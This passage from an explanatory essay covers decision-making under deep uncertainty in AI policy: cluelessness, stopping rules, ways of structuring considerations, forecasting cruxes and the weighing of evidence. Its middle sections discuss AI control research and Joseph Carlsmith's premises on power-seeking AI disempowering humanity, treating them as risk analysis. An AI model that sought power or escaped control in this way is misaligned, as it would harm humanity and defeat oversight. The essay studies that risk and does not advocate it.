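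An expected value can cover only the outcomes someone has listed. Analysts can add "everything else" as a final entry, but people in the fault-tree experiments gave that entry much too small a share. The researchers in those experiments knew which branches they had removed, whereas nobody knows what is missing from a list of the ways AI could affect the distant future.

DiGiovanni also doubts that people can estimate what they're missing from the considerations they have found so far. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious, then finds the argument that this could help a dangerous AI win human sympathy and take over. Whether they should now expect the arguments they haven't found to count against the campaign too depends on how likely they were to find this one under each possible set of undiscovered arguments. People find arguments through their friends,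 reading and interests, and they may notice mostly reasons to act if they are eager to act, or mostly dangers if they are anxious. DiGiovanni sees no sensible way to quantify this process, and therefore no sensible way to assign probabilities to what people haven't found.

Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help much, because each added feature multiplies the number of categories, and each category remains vague. In the welfare campaign, the analyst might specify a future in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend tend to cooperate with people who treat them well. The analyst would still need to know how much more these systems cooperate when treated well, and whether a sufficiently powerful system would cooperate with anyone.

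DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have unintended goals. DiGiovanni supposes that this research could lower the chance that such systems disempower humanity and then colonise space by up to two percentage points, or raise it by up to one, for instance by making AI companies complacent. The value of success is also uncertain, because both human-led and AI-led futures range from very good to very bad. On these figures, the research is better than doing nothing under some estimates and worse under others, so DiGiovanni concludes that we should suspend judgement about its overall effect.

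DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", so the example cannot show that control research is as likely to do harm as the ranges allow. The argument relies on the claim that nobody could justify narrower ranges. That claim is most convincing for DiGiovanni's intended readers, who give weight to every consequence for every being, however distant. DiGiovanni accepts that we can compare options well enough when our goals are local. A ministry that wants fewer deaths from AI accidents over the next ten years has a much easier problem, although it still has to worry about complacent companies. An organisation trying to prevent human extinction this century is somewhere in between, because it can study how its policies affect the risk, but its reason for giving extinction so much weight may depend on a judgement about the far future.

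### Replies to the argument

The dispute continues. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited responses to DiGiovanni on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It offered $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. One published entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear at what point an understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this difficulty but thinks that judgements about the good of everyone, everywhere, are well past that point.

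An older reply is that unknown effects cancel out. If I have no idea whether the considerations I have missed favour licensing or oppose it, I may as well treat them as neutral and decide on the ones I have. This reasoning works for the example of helping an old lady cross the road. But analysts usually know something about what they have missed. They may know, for example, that their colleagues all come from AI companies, or that the last three surprises all counted against regulation. Such facts suggest that the missed considerations lean one way, but don't show how large a correction to make, so making no correction is also a guess.

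Others would rely on broad heuristics that have worked well in many circumstances, such as keeping the peace, cooperating and avoiding irreversible steps. Brian Tomasik, a writer on altruism, imagines someone in 1800 trying to do as much good as possible. That person could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but would have done well to promote peace and better institutions. The objection is that these heuristics worked in a world run by humans, and the transition to advanced AI may not resemble it. Sharing research openly has served science well for centuries, but that is weak evidence for publishing a model that can help design a pathogen. Heuristics can also conflict, as "cooperate with rivals" and "keep dangerous tools away from reckless people" do when the rival is reckless.

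The researcher Jesse Clifton has developed a third reply, bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. A donor who is sure that bed nets save children this year, but has no idea how they affect the chance of extinction, has a reason to give and no usable reason not to. Bracketing treats the unknown effects as providing no guidance, rather than assuming that they add up to zero.

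Bracketing can give different answers depending on how the analyst groups the effects. One analyst could adopt the reporting rule because she is confident that the agency will receive some useful warnings and clueless about everything else. Another could reject it because the only effect she is confident about is that some companies will look less hard for faults. Unless they have a reason to prefer one grouping, people can use bracketing to reach whichever conclusion they like. Some institutions do have a reason. A product-safety regulator, for example, can set aside effects on the distant future because it has a legal duty to prevent injuries to consumers. Someone whose whole aim is to improve the distant future can't justify setting aside those effects in this way.

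DiGiovanni prefers to bracket at a different level, as developed in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). If the overall good of the universe gives no guidance, people can still act on their other values, such as honesty and care for those close to them. This avoids the grouping problem, because the line between those values and the overall good isn't arbitrary in the same way. But it helps a policy analyst little, since an honest and caring person could be on either side of the licensing debate. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another competition entry, would begin with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating total welfare. This approach is closer to what most policy analysts already do.

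### When to stop searching

Bostrom had no definite answer about what people should do in the meantime. He suggested that they avoid hasty action, especially if it is irreversible, and fund more analysis. When a startling new argument appears, they should change their estimates by less than it seems to warrant, because more such arguments will probably follow. People unsure about ethics could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would agree on. They could also give more weight to near-term goals while their reasoning about the far future remains unstable, and help civilisation get better at deliberating.

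The basic way to decide when to stop searching is to compare the cost of delay with the chance that more searching changes the choice, multiplied by what the change would be worth. Suppose that a badly designed reporting rule would cost £200 million more than a good one, and that another month of consultation has a 5% chance of revealing the flaw in time. That month is worth £10 million. If each month without a rule costs £6 million, the government should consult. If the first month reveals nothing and the chance for the next falls to 2%, a second month is worth only £4 million, and the government should decide without it.

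The case for further research depends on the chance of finding a crucial consideration before the deadline, which may be far lower than the chance that one exists. An analyst might think it 40% likely that some undiscovered argument would reverse the case for a policy, but only 1% likely that another month's work would find it. The 40% chance is a reason for modesty, and perhaps for a policy that is easy to repeal, but not for waiting a month.

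Recent experience gives a rough idea of the second figure. If the last 15 people consulted all added something but nobody changed the choice, the next person probably won't change it either. Two analysts can also estimate the total number of considerations by making separate lists and applying a method ecologists use to count animals. If each lists 20 considerations and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25, and the two have found 24 of them. If only five appear on both, the estimated total is 80 and they have found 35. The method assumes that the lists are independent and every item is equally easy to find. Analysts with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the true total is probably higher. A third list is a better test if it comes from someone with a different background than if it comes from the same office.

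Bostrom's comparison with chess suggests another approach. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and then scores the position by rough signs of strength, such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. Bostrom wanted similar signs for the long-term future that are easy to recognise and reliably good or bad. The tentative list in his talk included more international cooperation and slower progress in computer hardware. Faster computers would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI, and might let people build it without understanding it well. But Bostrom noted that slower hardware progress could be bad if some other technology were about to cause extinction and AI might prevent it.

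The slides also mention quiescence search, a refinement that many chess programs use. A program that stops searching just after its queen takes a pawn may miss that the opponent is about to take the queen, so these programs keep searching until no major captures are pending. Similarly, an analyst should at least look for the obvious reply before stopping if the latest consideration has just reversed the recommendation. If the last several considerations have only changed details, stopping is safer.

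How long to search also depends on whether the decision can be undone. A legislature can pass a reporting rule that expires after three years and keep looking for objections while it is in force. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back, so it has reason to search longer first. Waiting can have irreversible effects too. If a government spends a year studying whether to restrict such releases and a company publishes a dangerous model in the eighth month, the copies already downloaded will remain even if a restriction passes at the end of the year.

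## How should considerations be organised, and what can a structure hide?

Once analysts have finished listing considerations, rearranging the list can reveal which items depend on one another, which overlap, and what is missing. Every arrangement also makes something harder to see, so it helps to try more than one.

### One list in five forms

Suppose an AI company must decide whether to publish the weights of a new model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and modify it. If the company keeps the weights private, customers can still pay to use the model on the company's computers. An analyst has collected eight considerations.

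| For publishing | Against publishing |
|---|---|
| Outside researchers could study the model closely and find its faults | Anyone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards |
| Hospitals and small firms could adapt it cheaply | Criminals could use it for fraud, hacking or worse |
| Users could keep sensitive data on their own machines | The company could not recall the copies if a dangerous fault came to light |
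| Customers would depend less on a few large companies | Hostile governments could build on it for nothing |

A for-and-against table like this takes minutes to make, and it would show at once if the analyst had thought only of dangers. But the number of items depends on how the analyst worded them, so having four on each side doesn't mean the decision is close. The table doesn't show that three of the four objections are parts of one objection, which is that criminals could use the model. Removing the safeguards matters mainly because criminals could then use it, and the company's inability to recall copies matters mainly because criminals would keep theirs.

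To build a tree of objectives, the analyst asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the only answer is that it matters for its own sake. The last item is an end, and the items before it are means.

- Fewer people come to harm
  - Criminals get less help from AI
    - The model's safeguards stay in place
    - The company can withdraw a dangerous model
  - Researchers find faults early
- More people benefit from useful AI
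  - Hospitals and small firms can adapt models to their needs
- Private information stays private
- No company or government becomes too powerful
  - Customers can choose between suppliers
  - Hostile governments have to pay for their own research

The tree makes the double counting easy to see, because the safeguards and the power to withdraw a model sit beneath the same end. It also groups items that were on opposite sides of the table. Outside scrutiny is a reason to publish, but it serves the same end as the safeguards, so someone who cares only about preventing harm has reasons on both sides. Gaps show up as branches with few means beneath them. The branch on useful AI has only one, which might prompt the analyst to ask whether cheaper paid access would do as much good. But the tree contains no probabilities or amounts, so it would look the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous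 one.

A tree of sub-questions splits the decision into things that somebody could go and find out.

- How much harm would publishing add?
  - How much could the model help a criminal once the safeguards are gone?
  - How much of that help can criminals already get elsewhere?
- How much benefit would publishing add?
  - What could users do with the weights that they could not do with paid access?
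  - What would outside researchers find that the company's own staff would miss?
- Would waiting six months change either answer?

None of the eight considerations mentioned what criminals can get elsewhere, yet this may decide the matter. If another company has already published a similar model, publishing this one adds little harm, and probably little benefit. The analyst found the gap because estimating how much harm publishing would add requires asking what to compare it with. This form is risky when colleagues divide the work. If one studies the harm and another the benefit, neither may notice that both answers depend on how capable the model is.

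An argument map has the conclusion at the top, the reasons for and against it underneath, and each objection attached to the claim it disputes. The analyst groups claims that support a reason only when taken together. For example, "Publishing would lead to serious crime" holds only if the model gives criminals real help, they cannot get the same help elsewhere, and they have the skill and the computers to run it. If any of these claims is false, the reason fails, however good the evidence for the other two. Argument maps are therefore good for finding unstated premises, and teachers use them in critical-thinking courses. They are poor at showing how much each claim matters. An objection to a minor point takes up as much room as an objection to the main one, and a claim that people enjoy arguing about gets a large branch even if it is unimportant.

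In a causal diagram, boxes stand for things that can vary and arrows for the influence of one on another. Part of the diagram for this decision might run as follows:

- publishing → people remove the safeguards → more crime → people come to harm
- publishing → outside research → researchers find faults → safer models in future
- capability of the model → more crime
- capability of the model → more useful products

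The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by international experts, is arranged similarly. It first covers misuse, malfunctions and wider social risks, then has a separate section on how open-weight models affect AI risks. This is better than listing openness as another risk, which would count the same harms twice.

The two arrows from capability show that benefit and harm both depend on it, which the other forms left out and which can change the decision. Suppose the company thinks its model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model would bring benefits worth 10 and harm worth 12, and a weak one benefits worth 2 and harm worth 1. The average benefit is 6 and the average harm 6.5, so anyone who estimates the two separately will advise against publishing. But publishing has a net value of +1 if the model is weak and −2 if it is strong. The company should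 therefore test the model and publish it only if it is weak.

Causal diagrams can hide things too. Leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that one thing has no effect on another. People in the fault-tree experiments barely noticed missing branches, so readers are unlikely to notice a missing arrow. The diagrams also have no natural place for considerations that aren't about effects, such as the belief that scientists have a right to publish their work.

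An analyst with time for only one of these should probably choose the sub-questions, because they revealed the largest gap here. The table is best kept for presenting a conclusion to a reader in a hurry, after the analyst has merged the overlapping items.

### How abstract the question should be

All five forms take the question as given, but it may be at the wrong level of abstraction. Clarke's list of useful skills in *Some talent needs in AI governance* includes knowing when one can ignore the details of a policy. Sometimes it makes sense to assess a whole category of policies, such as agreements to stop advanced AI from spreading between countries. At other times it is more useful to ask whether particular companies should adopt a particular procedure for testing models. Abstraction saves effort and lets people reason about many similar cases at once, but Clarke warns that they can underestimate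 how much predictive power they lose.

A question is too broad if one answer would not fit nearly every case it covers. "Should companies publish model weights?" has no such answer, because it covers both a small translation program and a model that could help design a pathogen. "Should this company publish this model in March?" can be too narrow, because an analyst who starts afresh with every release may overlook the precedent each one sets. A legislator needs a question in between, such as which dangerous abilities should bar a company from publishing a model's weights.

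The breadth of a question matters in a similar way. The second edition of the expert review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This allows closer analysis of the most uncertain subjects, but makes the contents page a less complete checklist of AI's harms.

### Finding cruxes

Most items in a good structure are not cruxes. An analyst can find the cruxes with the same test used for filler, by asking what would change if an item were true or false, but counting only changes to the recommendation. The most alarming item in the table may be that people can remove a published model's safeguards, but if nobody disputes it, it can't explain why people disagree. A better candidate for a crux is whether criminals can already download an equally good model.

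Two people who disagree can each list their cruxes and look for one they share, but they may not find any. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people worried about AI catastrophe and people sceptical of it. The questions that would most inform one group were largely different from those that would most inform the other. The worried group's top cruxes tended to concern alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said they would change their views if real systems showed the dangerous abilities that the theory predicted.

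A shared list of questions may also miss the source of a disagreement. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a later essay on the FRI's work, argues that people often disagree because they divide up the world differently. It suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem, putting one's own probabilities into it, and seeing what result they give. People find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build their own.

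### Conditional trees

The FRI has also tried to measure how much a crux matters. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000) by 2100. They then named an event that they thought at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, often 2030, and that would greatly raise their estimate. They gave a new estimate assuming the event had happened, then repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, in which each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen" and each branch has its own probability of extinction.

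The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and their answers helped the researchers choose a smaller set for longer study.

They scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to move a person's forecast. If *p* is the current probability of extinction and *q* is the probability after learning the answer, the size of the move is

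*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the forecast doesn't change and grows as the forecast moves further. The score is the average of the divergences for "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. The researchers then divided it by the highest score possible for that person, which a question would get if its answer settled the matter completely.

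One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. They saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving about freely, and would raise their estimate to 10% if that happened. Otherwise, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05%, because half of the original risk came from futures where it happened (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005). The moves are 0.367 for "yes" and 0.00015 for "no", so the weighted average is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020. The maximum for someone at 0.1% is 0.0079, so the question scores about 25% of the maximum. An event with an even chance of happening that would move the same person to 0.12% or 0.08% scores about 0.25%, a hundredth as much.

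For the superforecasters, the questions from the interviews due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people on those sites often choose questions that interest them without considering what the answers would imply about extinction.

The rankings of individual questions are much less reliable. The question about money, voting and movement ranked first among the 2030 questions, with an average score of 3.55%, but the other seven superforecasters' scores averaged only about 0.5%. None of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant. Another limitation is that the score measures how far people expect to change their minds, so someone with foolish beliefs about what leads to what can produce a very high one.

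The same event can raise one group's estimate of the risk and lower another's. The experts' most informative question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. A "yes" would multiply their estimate by 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned AGI would most likely have no AGI at all. In a single diagram for both groups, the arrow from this event to the risk would need a different sign for each group.

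The researchers concluded that the process took too much labour for most uses and recommended shorter interviews with fewer questions. In August 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus opened the extinction question and four of the best indicators to the public (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Nobody can check whether people change their forecasts by as much as they said they would until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

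### Mapping a whole debate

The more ambitious *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to put the entire argument about catastrophic AI risk into one structure. It mapped the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements, and the relationships between them, drawing on a wide reading of the literature and conversations with experts. It built on an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team, which included Clarke, put the map into software that could take probability estimates. They hoped eventually to let users replace the experts' numbers with their own and see how the chance of a given catastrophe changed.

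Building such a map by hand is slow, and the debate moves on in the meantime. In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) took up the idea and used language models to extract an argument's structure and probabilities from text. That would make maps faster to build, but a map extracted from an essay omits whatever the essay leaves out.

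### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to break AI risk into steps and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability below is the chance that a premise is true if all the premises before it are true.

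| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
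| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figures are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, having already called the numbers unstable in the original report. Putting low or high values into every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were salient that day. Carlsmith also worried that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and that most of the friends and colleagues who discussed the subject with him were already concerned about it.

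Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates that ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half were at 2% or below, and three were at 30% or above. The average is nearly useless with so wide a spread, but the estimates for each premise show where the reviewers disagreed. The most sceptical reviewer and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose overall estimate was 65%, almost agreed about when such systems would be possible (75% and 77%). They gave 0.1% and 75% on the difficulty of making the systems safe, and 0.5% and 95% on whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of human power. Further debate between them about timelines would have done little to resolve their disagreement.

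Other researchers have reused Carlsmith's structure with their own evidence or numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its claims to his premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rebuilt and extended the argument in modelling software, using probability distributions instead of single figures.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

Carlsmith's argument uses sequence thinking. A common objection to such arguments is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a low answer almost regardless of the subject. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. Someone who is fairly confident of every step can therefore doubt the conclusion, and people who dislike sounding certain will rarely give a step more than 90%.

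Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find this hard to imagine. Suppose that a disaster needs six separate failures by governments and companies, and that these institutions are equally likely to be all competent or all incompetent. Each failure has a 20% chance if they are competent and an 80% chance if they are incompetent. Considered alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the true figure is ½ × 0.2⁶ + ½ × 0.8⁶, or about 13%. After five failures, anyone should be almost sure that the institutions are incompetent, and should therefore put the probability of the sixth at about 80% rather than 50%.

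Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, made this case in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He observed that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each step drives the answer towards 1 in 2*ⁿ* for *n* steps, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares feared that the method had largely produced Carlsmith's figure.

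Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. Another version listed ways for things to go well. Soares replied that this list did not help, because survival still required only one step to go right, while catastrophe required all of them to go wrong. He argued that a fair test would also make survival depend on several conditions. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. At 50%, 75% and 60%, these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those numbers and offered them only to show how the estimate changes when survival is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

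In replies within Soares's comments, Carlsmith said that some arguments really do have many parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as the claim that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after winning the lottery. The skill is to split an argument where it naturally divides, and to make anything that links several steps its own premise. Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it. Carlsmith also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions to survive, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. But Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism, and was considering raising the probability of the fifth premise because a world with a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be one where humans lose everything.

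The length of the chain explains only a little of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares gave the three premises of the short version 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, and then gave the six premises quick estimates that multiplied to 69%. Doubling the number of premises lowered his total by eight percentage points, while his and Carlsmith's answers to the short version differed by more than 70. They disagreed about AI itself, and especially about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting. Soares cited Covid-19, a warning about pandemics that drew a feeble response, while Carlsmith cited the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This comparison isn't a clean test of the method, since each knew their earlier answer when giving the later one. A better test would give different versions to different people.

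### Unpacking a possibility makes it seem likelier

People tend to judge a claim less probable when it is split into steps that must all happen, and more probable when it is split into alternative ways it could happen. In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event brings more supporting evidence to mind. In their theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)), where *s* is the strength of the evidence each description brings to mind. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a randomly chosen US death was due to natural causes at 58%. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

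The same could easily happen with the decision about weights. Suppose "serious misuse" has support of 2 and "no serious misuse" has support of 8, so people judge misuse 20% likely. If the analyst instead writes "fraud, hacking or biological attack", and these have support of 1.5, 1 and 1, the judgement rises to 3.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 30%, even though nobody has learned anything new. The car-repair experiments fit this theory, since people gave much more weight to causes when they had their own branches than when they were grouped under "all other problems".

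The effect depends on the examples. Sloman, Rottenstreich, Wisniewski and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking*, found that listing unusual examples of a category could make the whole category seem less likely. A report that illustrated misuse only with far-fetched plots might therefore reassure its readers. Either way, whoever chooses the structure has some influence over the answer, even if they don't intend it. An analyst who divides the harms of publishing into six branches and leaves the benefits as one should expect readers to come away worried. The analyst should treat both sides equally, as with the prompts for generating considerations, and can also show different versions of the structure to different colleagues to see how much their answers differ.

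### When splitting an estimate helps

Decomposition has a better record for estimating quantities, at least under some conditions. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected it to help when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it. In earlier studies, splitting the quantity into factors had made estimates more accurate on the nine problems of this type, but not on six others. They then found the same pattern in their own experiments with 280 people and ten problems. When the quantity was neither extreme nor very uncertain, splitting it often made the estimates worse.

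Errors in the parts of an estimate partly cancel, but they also accumulate. If someone multiplies three factors, each typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is off by a factor of two. Errors also cancel much less when they aren't independent, for example when an analyst is too pessimistic about every factor.

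These experiments used quantities that the researchers could look up, so they are only indirect evidence about one-off events such as the catastrophe in Carlsmith's report. They are more useful for the smaller questions inside a policy decision. An analyst who wants to know how many people would use a published model for fraud has little sense of the total, and would probably do better to estimate the number of downloads, the share of users with criminal aims and the share of those who would get the model to work. If the analyst wants to know how many staff an agency needs to check such releases, and a colleague has run a similar agency, it is probably better to ask that colleague directly.

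## How do many weak considerations combine?

After organising a set of considerations, an analyst still has to combine them, and usually no single one is decisive. People often confuse combining evidence to judge whether a factual claim is true (for example, whether thieves have stolen a particular AI model) with combining reasons to decide what to do (for example, whether to make companies report thefts). The statistician I. J. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, points out that evidence concerns only probabilities, while rational action also depends on how good or bad the outcomes would be.

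Suppose four newspapers report the same theft. The reports are evidence for one fact, and that fact is one reason for a reporting rule. An analyst who lists the reports as four reasons for the rule has confused establishing a fact with weighing it. People make the same mistake when they treat a well-proven reason as an important one. Everyone may agree that the rule would take a day of a lawyer's time at each company every month, but their certainty doesn't make that burden any larger.

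### Updating by odds

To update on evidence about a claim, a person multiplies their odds that the claim is true by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an analyst thinks it 20% likely that the theft happened. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A newspaper then reports the theft, and the analyst judges that such a report is twice as likely if the theft happened as if it didn't. The odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of about 33%.

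Three more newspapers then report the theft, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 when considered alone. If every newspaper found its own evidence, the odds are 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, a probability of 80%. But if all four are repeating one anonymous official, the last three reports would have appeared once the official had talked, whether or not the theft happened. Each of them therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 33%.

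Most real cases fall in between, so the analyst has to estimate each new likelihood ratio given the evidence already counted. If the later newspapers did a little checking of their own, each of their reports might have a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The odds are then 0.25 × 2 × 1.3³, or about 1.1, and the probability is 52%.

Earlier evidence can also make a later piece stronger. Good gives an example from a murder trial. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz had argued that courts should not hear about a husband's history of beating his wife, because few such men go on to murder their wives. Good replied that the court also knows that somebody has murdered this woman. Using Dershowitz's statistics, Good put the odds of the husband's guilt at about 10 to 1 before considering any other evidence. Similarly, few AI companies that skip a security audit will have a model leak, but once a model has leaked from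 one of five companies, a skipped audit is a good clue to which one.

An analyst can double count evidence that already shaped the starting probability. Good warned jurors not to treat the fact that someone is on trial as evidence of guilt, because the prosecution is about to present the evidence that led to the trial. Similarly, an analyst whose initial estimate of 20% came from a general impression of the week's headlines should not then update on those headlines.

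### Two meanings of "weight"

Good's *Weight of Evidence* uses the logarithms of likelihood ratios because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. Alan Turing had used the same idea in the Second World War to break German naval codes. The unit, the deciban, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and one deciban is about the smallest difference in the weight of evidence that people can perceive. A likelihood ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, a ratio of 4 is about 6, and a ratio of 10 is 10. In the theft example, the analyst starts at −6 decibans. Four independent reports add 12, which brings the total to +6, or odds of 4. A single report would bring it to −3, or odds of 0.5.

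Good's simplest example is a die that may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six has a likelihood ratio of 2 and adds about 3 decibans to the case for loading. Every other throw has a ratio of 0.8 and subtracts about 1. Three throws without a six therefore roughly cancel one six, although the six is more memorable. Similarly, news that a model has been stolen gets attention, but few people notice the small piece of opposing evidence from each month in which nobody finds the stolen model in use.

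Turing also worked out how much the total weight of evidence is likely to vary when it comes from many small, independent pieces. In decibans, its standard deviation is about three times the square root of its average, a result Good called "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". If the evidence favours the truth by 9 decibans on average (a factor of about 8), the standard deviation is also about 9, so the total will favour the wrong answer about one time in six, even if the analyst has judged every piece correctly.

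In *The Weight of Arguments*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) used "weight" differently, to mean the amount of relevant evidence a person has, whichever side it favours. Two analysts might both think a claim 50% likely, one because she knows nothing about it and the other because he has read 40 studies that split evenly. Each has a net total of zero decibans, but his view has much more weight in Keynes's sense. One new study might reasonably change her estimate a lot but should hardly change his. Keynes's weight is therefore relevant to whether to look for more evidence before deciding, although Keynes said he was unsure how much it mattered.

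Keynes thought that new evidence always increases an argument's weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* describes Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence can reveal that people know less than they thought. This happens to an analyst who discovers that four reports came from one official.

### Finding shared sources

Claims about AI often have fewer sources than they appear to. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search, to two sources. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. An estimate published later that year combined his remark with a figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search from a 2009 Google blog post.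 Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and search engines had changed considerably since 2009. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated either the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison.

Optimists do this too. The claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% comes from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which did not publish the calculation. A 2023 report commissioned by Google gives the same figure, but the Boston Consulting Group wrote that report too.

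A claim can be true even if tracing it to its source shows that little evidence supports it. Luccioni and colleagues also examined the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 estimate for an unusually compute-intensive procedure, and the same study included models whose training emitted as little as 26 pounds. But Meta's own figure for its Llama 3 models is more than 40 times the five-car estimate, so dismissing the claim as a myth would have been badly wrong for the largest models.

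Readers are poor at allowing for shared sources. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil 2019), 240 Americans read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one article on each side. Two other groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, but the optimistic articles cited four different experts in one group and the same expert in the other. On a 100-point scale, the group with four experts was 15 points more confident of improvement than the group that read one article on each side, and the group with one expert was 13 points more confident. Most participants had noticed which experts the articles cited.

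Those readers might reasonably have assumed that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials. So the second experiment used essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check anything, and gave the same six facts to everyone who read the supporting essays. The gains were 12 and 11 points. Later research is a little more encouraging. RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe* describes an experiment in which people gave more credit to several sources when they understood that each had gathered its own evidence. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 claims, and most, but not all, ignored whether the people who agreed had used the same sources.

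An analyst can check whether sources are independent by following each citation back to somebody who measured or witnessed something. Identical round numbers or comparisons suggest a shared source. It also helps to ask whether the later author would have noticed a mistake in the earlier work. An expert who accepts a famous argument for AI risk after spending a month looking for flaws adds some evidence. Experts who just read it and agreed add very little, even if there are ten of them.

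### Counting reasons for an action

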